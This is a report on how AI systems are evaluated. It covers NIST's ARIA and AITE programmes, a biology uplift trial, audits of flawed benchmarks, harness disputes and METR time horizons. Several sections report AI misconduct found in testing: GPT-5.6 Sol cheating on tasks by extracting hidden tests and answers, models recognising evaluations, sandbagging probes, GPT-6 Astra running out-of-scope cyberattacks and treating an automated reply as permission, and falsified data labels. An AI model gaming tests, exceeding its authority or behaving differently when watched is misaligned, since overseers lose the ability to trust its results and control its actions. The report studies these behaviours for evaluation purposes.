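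Using the highest level's score is cautious because it prevents an average from hiding a serious problem at one level. But it also means that Application C's combined score depends entirely on scripted prompts. The score would have been 6.30 even if every field tester had been delighted with the application, or moderately annoyed by it. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.2.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Combined |
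|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing these applications with one another, because each did a different task. Comparing the levels for a single application is more informative. Fixed prompts made A and B look less risky than field testing did, and made C look much riskier, so no constant correction to the prompt results could predict the field results. The choice of prompts may explain some of the discrepancy, since each scenario had only three to eight.

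The lower branches of the tree can change what a score means. Application B scored 4.29 in field testing, but its score for revealing spoilers, according to the testers, was 0.0, the best possible. It scored 5.00 on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which appears to correspond to the midpoint of the questionnaire's seven-point scale, so the testers were lukewarm about the chatbot even though it did not give away plots. A real strength of the tree is that someone worried about leaks can check the branch that measures them.

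Other branches barely distinguished the applications. In field testing, three chatbots with quite different jobs scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on one item about content quality.

### Annotators and the consortium's tool kit

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. If NIST had divided the dialogues evenly among seven applications and three levels, each combination would have had about 24. With 24 dialogues and a violation rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

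Four annotators made the 964 risk assessments. They found a guardrail violation in 185, found none in 445 and couldn't tell in 111. They never reached the question about violations in the remaining 223 because of their answer to an earlier question.

NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes how annotators receive training, apply a common scheme, and then go through feedback, calibration and a quality check. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations, so violations made up 18% of definite answers, down from 29% before calibration. The share may have fallen because annotators changed their minds or because the smaller calibrated set contained easier dialogues.

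NIST's annotation statistics don't include an agreement coefficient, a measure of how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. Without one, a second laboratory that found violations in 25% of the same dialogues wouldn't know whether its result differed from NIST's because annotators ordinarily vary or because something had gone wrong.

The consortium's annotation task group is supposed to support a tool kit for assessments of this kind. It could help most by publishing the annotation rules with worked examples and a set of dialogues that any laboratory could use to check its annotators against NIST's. In 2024, NIST suggested that consortium members might eventually help produce ARIA-style evaluations at scale, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*. In September 2026, NIST published a planning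 manual that describes the components of such an evaluation.

NIST acknowledges that, in the pilot, it chose which annotation and questionnaire items would count towards the score only after testing had finished. It says future evaluations can build this choice into the design. It also plans to explore weighting some items more than others, and to work out how uncertainty in the data carries through to the combined score. Until somebody has done that, Greenberg and colleagues consider measurement trees better suited to describing AI models than to comparing them.

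Future versions may let agencies and industries adjust their robustness scores to the risks they are willing to accept, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. This would suit an agency choosing a chatbot for its own staff. But two agencies could then give the same chatbot different scores for the same behaviour, so they would need to publish the unadjusted results too.

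### Uplift and its control group

ARIA also lacks a comparison group. If 80% of field testers got a safe meal plan, NIST couldn't tell whether they would have done as well with a cookbook. This comparison is essential for assessing misuse, because a chatbot that repeats what people can easily find online may add very little danger.

NAAIMES (2026) treats uplift studies as a separate kind of evaluation from automated tests, and gives internet access as an example of the status quo against which to measure uplift. Uplift can also be a benefit. NIST hopes that its work with OpenMined, which makes software for sharing data securely, will help people measure uplift in workers' productivity.

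There is no settled method for such studies. NIST released the first public draft of its guidance, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Until there is a final version, researchers have to decide for themselves whom to recruit, what the control group may use, which outcomes to count and what to report.

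A control group without AI is becoming harder to arrange. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to block those summaries. An AI-free group also no longer reflects the tools most people have. A developer deciding whether to release a model may learn more by giving the control group the best model already on the market, because the comparison would show what the new model adds. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added overall still needs the AI-free group. Both studies could be correct even if the same model shows large uplift over the AI-free group and almost none over the group with the existing model.

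### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in biological laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. Biologists use the virus in question to carry genes into cells, and it is not known to cause disease.

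The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some answers about biology. Everyone attended a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in, so the course didn't favour either group.

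An independent statistician assigned participants to the two groups using NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that the assignments weren't manipulated. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before delivering them, and the staff who scored them didn't know whose they were. Participants knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind.

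Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
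| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The main result depends on very few people, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

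AI users seem to have done better at growing cells, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The significant result in the last row is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, and those people may have differed between the groups.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task without AI, about 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis because few people had finished, so it should count for less than one planned in advance.

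They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has completed the first five. A few good participants can therefore put their group ahead at all of the steps.

### Why the result shows neither safety nor danger

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps novices make viruses. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

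Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of one-sided test.

The participants also weren't especially good at using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have been able to identify problems with their cells from one. A determined attacker could practise for longer or hire someone more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

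The trial also doesn't show that the models were dangerous. The estimate of 1.4 is compatible with no benefit. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project without attracting attention. Five people managed the core tasks without AI, so some of the risk would exist even without chatbots.

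The results suggest why AI helped with parts of the work but not the whole. Suppose a novice has a 70% chance of growing the cells, a 15% chance of assembling the DNA and a 50% chance of producing the virus, and the chances are independent. The chance of completing all three is 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.5, or about 5%. If AI raises the chance of growing the cells to 85%, the total rises only to about 6%. If it instead raises the chance of assembling the DNA to 60%, the total rises to 21%.

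DNA assembly was one of the tasks that most participants in the trial failed. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and the novices couldn't spot the errors.

The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, because stronger models have since replaced all those it tested. It started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors with DNA sequences. A much larger share of novices might succeed today if those errors were the main obstacle, but a better chatbot might change little if the main obstacle was learning to handle cells and equipment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful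 resource, ahead of any single AI model, which gives some support to the second possibility.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the laboratory results. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. A control group is needed to show whether a chatbot helped people, because a questionnaire like ARIA's can show only whether they like it.

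### Cost, ethics and the pace of new models

Human trials are expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of nearly 23,000 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, paying them would cost about $570,000, before staff, equipment or materials. Wages for a trial of the same length with 500 people would come to about $1.9 million. Few laboratories could afford that, and a second laboratory would have to pay for its own trial to check whether the result is reproducible.

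It would be unethical to teach 500 people to make a dangerous virus to find out whether they can, even if a study had the money to do it. An ethics board approved the Cambridge trial, participants gave written consent, and an advisory board of security and virology experts considered the risks of publication before authorising it. The trial's funders had two representatives on that advisory board. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, who have an interest in the result. The researchers reduced the scope for interference by registering their main outcome in advance and keeping control of the design.

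The choice of participants can change the result of an uplift study. In Hong and colleagues' study, four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half were studying or working in biological fields. They probably learned faster than the average member of the public, but they lacked the training of a graduate student in virology, who could spot a chatbot's mistakes and ask better questions. AI might help such a student more because she can use its answers, or less because she already knows them. The study's result therefore doesn't apply to the public or to graduate students in virology, and a report on uplift needs to describe its participants as carefully as its models.

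Proxy tasks make human testing safer, but they weaken its conclusions. Hong and colleagues' proxy, handling a harmless virus, is fairly close to the real concern because handling a dangerous virus needs many of the same skills. ARIA's television spoilers are a much weaker proxy for dangerous information. A developer may have worked for months to stop its model explaining nerve gas and spent little or no time on the plot of *Friends*, so the model could leak spoilers and still refuse to explain nerve gas. The pilot didn't test dangerous information, so it couldn't show whether models that leak spoilers also tend to leak dangerous information.

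Speed may be the hardest problem. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, which is not slow by scientific standards. A developer that ran a similar trial before every release would have to hold each model back for months.

Researchers could save some time by keeping the protocol, the laboratory and the scoring ready, so that only the models change. They could also count the steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues recommend, because this provides more information than recording only whether the person finished. But a group tested in 2025 would make a poor control for a model tested in 2027, since the participants and the internet would both have changed. Each new trial would therefore need its own control group, which would about double the number of people required.

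## Audits of benchmarks and disputed scores

Few laboratories can afford human trials, so developers mostly quote benchmark scores when they release a model. Several groups have recently checked these benchmarks and found undefined concepts, errors in answer keys and questions that were already in models' training data. In each of two well-known cases, a model received very different scores on the same test.

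### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support the claims they draw from them. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. A language model discarded most of the unsuitable ones, and 29 specialists reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each, a specialist recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its questions came from and how its makers scored the answers.

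| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The makers define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| All the questions come from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Some of the questions do | A further 27.0% |
| The makers give evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| The makers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

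Multiplying the first figure by the 52.2% of definitions that are widely accepted gives only about 41% of benchmarks that measure a concept with a widely accepted definition. The problem is probably worse for tests of risk, since Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept.

Convenience sampling, or using data that is easy to obtain, can bias a test in ways its makers don't notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

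These percentages are approximate because the specialists often disagreed. Two of them independently reviewed each of 46 sampled papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review covers only papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

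A paper can also define its concept carefully and still contain bad questions. Somebody has to check the questions one at a time to find the bad ones.

### Errors in questions and answer keys

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

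OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the problem description didn't mention. For one problem, the programmers had fixed three bugs together and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one.

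The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that the engineers rechecked, not among the whole benchmark, as the news site The Decoder reported. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, although the true share could be higher because the engineers did not recheck the other 362. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had very little room left to show progress.

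OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

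Models can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%, but only 531 were sound by the lower count of faults, so at least 56 of the tasks they passed were broken. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these had lenient tests that accepted incomplete repairs. Because overly strict tests lower a model's score and lenient tests raise it, nobody can correct the 80.3% simply by adding or subtracting a few points.

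FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final figure was 42%, as the institute corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in June and removed another 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If each of those errors caused the scoring software to reject the right answer, someone who solved all 50 problems correctly would have scored 62%.

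*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised all the scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. This matches what Voorhees found with search systems. However, the corrected Tier 4 was useful only briefly. In September, about three months after the correction, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for its GPT-6 Astra model.

| Benchmark | Who made it | Who audited it | Problems with faults |
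|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an earlier set | OpenAI | 82 of the 138 audited |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI | OpenAI | About 30% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | Epoch AI | 42% of 350 |

OpenAI made, funded or audited all three benchmarks, and its own models compete on them. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could have a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI published examples that any programmer can check, and it first noticed the contamination in its own models. FrontierMath is harder for outsiders to check because only twelve of its problems are public and OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the rest.

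The choice of problems to audit also affects which errors an auditor finds. OpenAI audited problems from SWE-bench Verified that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. If a test accepted faulty work, o3 would have been credited with a success, and the audit would probably have missed the error. Safety testers who copied this approach would find errors that make a model look less capable than it is, but miss many that make it look more capable.

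### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says people can solve every game, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Both statements can be true because the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

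In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both runs used the same set of partly withheld games. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
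| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mostly in how they handle memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so they still fit.

Each score therefore has its own measurand. The 62.7% measures how efficiently Astra plays with the same minimal memory as every other company's model, when it must decide for itself what to write down. The 99.9% measures how efficiently Astra plays together with the memory system OpenAI built for it. The 99.9% is also the highest of six results, so a laboratory repeating the test at maximum effort should expect a score closer to 98.6%.

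People who ignore the harness can easily make unfair comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is therefore 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

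OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of Sol on the public games, where the model scored 13.3% with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

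ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent basis for comparing companies, and thinks a truly general AI should manage with it. But a common harness, like a common prompt, can suit some models better than others, and models trained to rely on stored reasoning will lose more from the Standard harness than models that aren't. If every company brings its own harness, though, readers can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models.

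The higher score is more useful for most questions about risk. A person trying to misuse Astra would probably use its built-in memory features, so a regulator who relied on the 62.7% would underestimate what that person could do. A researcher studying how quickly models are improving at taking their own notes would prefer the lower score.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures skill at software tasks as a "50% time horizon". It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon differs from how long the model itself can run.

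METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

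METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks the model completes within the rules, given how often it breaks them |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Tasks the model completes on attempts where it doesn't cheat |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Tasks on which the model gets a passing score by any means |

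An invented example shows how the rule for scoring cheating changes the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, cheats in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, and the horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is longer. If the four cheating attempts are left out, the rate is three in six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

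None of these rules isolates the model's skill. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates what the model can do if it could have completed the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test that wouldn't exist in a customer's project. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

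The 11.3-hour figure matters most to an employer deciding whether to give Sol a week of programming, because the employer needs work that follows instructions. Someone worried about an AI system escaping its controls would also want to know how often and in what ways Sol cheated, which no single horizon can measure.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

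METR believes that task wording and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A second laboratory that gave Sol stricter instructions might therefore see less cheating and calculate a different horizon, even with the same tasks and scoring rule.

### Contamination and test recognition

Public benchmarks often end up in the text used to train models. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get each model to produce details it could have learned only from training. All three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to reproduce much of its description and solution. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, OpenAI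 used another model to check for leaks and had people review the strongest examples.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered nearly impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which software version introduced the setting. If the model solved all 31 from memory, memorization added 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over six months. Faulty tests increase this effect, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct answers.

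Contamination was much rarer in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Training a model on a benchmark's contents can bias an estimate of risk in either direction, depending on the kind of test. A model trained on a benchmark of dangerous biology questions will look more dangerous than it is, while one trained to refuse the exact prompts in a safety benchmark will look safer.

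A model that recognises a test might behave well only when it expects to be checked. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

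A model can recognise a test without knowing how to defeat it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research tested Sol for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. In about 70% of the samples where Sol tried to work out the test's purpose, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, and the strategies it chose were ineffective.

There is little public evidence from 2026 about how many points a model's score rises or falls when it recognizes that it is being tested. A laboratory could estimate this by giving a model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If 1% of the answers were harmful in the first setting and 4% in the second, the usual test would understate the rate of harmful answers by three-quarters. The main difficulty is making the second setting convincing, especially for an agent that can explore its surroundings.

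### Withheld data, new versions and standard harnesses

NIST addresses contamination by keeping test data away from developers. NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July. Organisations can submit unpublished data with a useful task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, and *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, for an unnamed example model.

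| Task | Trials | Measure | Score and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images of measurements from quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Decide whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public-safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

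Lower scores are better on all three. The example model did worse than chance on the genetics task, where tossing a coin would give an average error rate of 0.5, so the test has plenty of room to show improvement. NIST also publishes margins of error, which most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review lacked.

As with AILuminate, secrecy makes the test harder for outsiders to check. SWE-bench's problems are public, so programmers can look for faults in them. The errors in FrontierMath, whose problems are largely private, remained until its owner looked for them. NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government material.

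AITE also provides little evidence about AI risk so far, because none of its three tests measures harmful advice or dangerous capabilities. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on AITE "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. It thinks some generalisation might become possible with many more datasets. NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for the later phases. Participation is voluntary, so AITE has the same opt-out problem as AILuminate.

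OpenAI prefers new benchmarks that specialists write in private, and cites its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work. This approach avoids some of the faults of turning old software fixes into test questions, but it is expensive. When a developer writes and keeps the questions itself, everyone else also has to take its scores on trust.

New versions of a test can correct errors and replace easy questions, but their scores are not directly comparable with older ones. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the second GPT-4 version therefore became 3.6 times as large (1.55 / 0.43), although neither model had changed. METR also revised its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165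 days to 131.

Benchmark makers can make old and new scores comparable again by running old models on the new version, if those models are still available. This takes staff and computing time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

ARC Prize has responded to the dispute over harnesses by promising to publish clearly labeled results from both. Readers can use the Standard score to compare companies and the Provider Adapter score to judge a product under conditions closer to its maker's intended use. The Provider Adapter score is less open to inspection because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system stores.

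Publishing both also costs more. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's table for Astra cost about $360,000 in total. Few university laboratories could pay that to check the results, even if ARC Prize gave them the withheld games.

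## Operating limits: the conditions under which a result holds

ARC Prize's two scores for Astra were both accurate, each for the harness used to produce it. Makers of measuring instruments also know that results depend on conditions, and they state those conditions in the specification.

### Rated conditions and design domains

A laboratory balance might be guaranteed accurate to a tenth of a milligram for loads of up to 200 g and temperatures between 15 and 30 °C. The VIM calls these limits rated operating conditions, which must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. In a cold store the balance will still display a number, but the manufacturer no longer guarantees its accuracy.

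The VIM has a separate term, reference operating conditions, for the conditions prescribed for evaluating instruments or comparing results. These are usually narrower than the conditions in which an instrument can be used. For example, two laboratories might agree to compare balances at exactly 20 °C, although customers can use them between 15 and 30 °C.

Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped part of one city, at speeds below 70 km/h and without snow. If snow starts to fall, the taxi has to detect it and stop safely.

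For a general-purpose AI model, the list of conditions would include the model version, the harness, the tools, the active safeguards, the users, the language, the length of the task and the date. This list is harder to use than the one for a balance. A balance that works at 15 and 30 °C will very probably work at 22 °C, but a chatbot that works in English and Spanish may not work in Portuguese. Also, a taxi can detect snow with a sensor, whereas a chatbot must infer from a few sentences that a question is outside its domain.

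Under MEASURE 2.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Under MEASURE 2.6, they should evaluate the system's safety regularly and show that it can fail safely, especially beyond its knowledge limits. The invented county benefits office would record under 2.5 that nobody had tested its chatbot on households with foster children, and check under 2.6 that the chatbot sends such a family to a member of staff instead of guessing. Each organisation decides which conditions to record, so two suppliers could follow the framework and still produce documents that a buyer can't compare.

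### What the GPT-6 Astra tests support

In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that shows how much conditions matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set-up. UK AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every action, so Astra could not reach a real network. UK AISI tested the model before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

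GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. This is good evidence that, in these simulations and without the filters, Astra exceeded its authority more often than its predecessors did.

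Switching the filters off was a reasonable choice for that purpose. OpenAI explains that UK AISI also did so in a different cyber test, to measure the model's underlying capability. Metrologists would call this a reference condition. It lets an evaluator compare models without differences in their filters affecting the result, and it gives some idea of what could happen if the filters failed.

But customers buy Astra with its safeguards on. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but this doesn't establish how often they succeed. The rate in the same simulations would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3% if the safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks, or to 14.6% if they stopped half. Finding out which is closer would require repeating the test with the safeguards on. Even then, the result would apply only to difficult cyber exercises with an open internet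 connection, which few customers will set up.

The instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card gives figures from UK AISI's evaluation for two versions:

| What the instructions said about internet access | Runs with out-of-scope attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing explicit | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| More explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 0.1% to 1.4% |

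Changing the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, while Astra and Sol differed by a factor of 4.6 in the later figures. An evaluator who recorded the model version but not the wording of the task would therefore have left out the more important condition. A change in the tasks, the model version or the definition of an attack could explain the difference between 12.0% and 29.2%, and a reader can't combine the two figures without knowing which of these changed.

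The results also come from tests in which no person was available to answer Astra. It often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The results don't show what it would have done if a user had said no.

UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about its behaviour on a live network. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card. Simulation awareness is a reason for caution about the 29.2%, but a poor reason to dismiss it because, as UK AISI pointed out, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a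 real environment as simulated before they went out of scope in earlier security incidents.

### When the ranking changes too

Voorhees found that search systems kept almost the same ranking when different people judged the results. However, the ranking of OpenAI's models Astra and Sol changed when the conditions did. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI said at launch that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Astra also did better than Sol on two other tests in OpenAI's system card.

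| Test | What counted as misbehaviour | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber simulations | Completing an out-of-scope attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's launch comparison | Going beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks | Actions that a monitor flagged as severe | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Apollo Research's simulated research task | Falsifying data labels | 0.17% | 36% |

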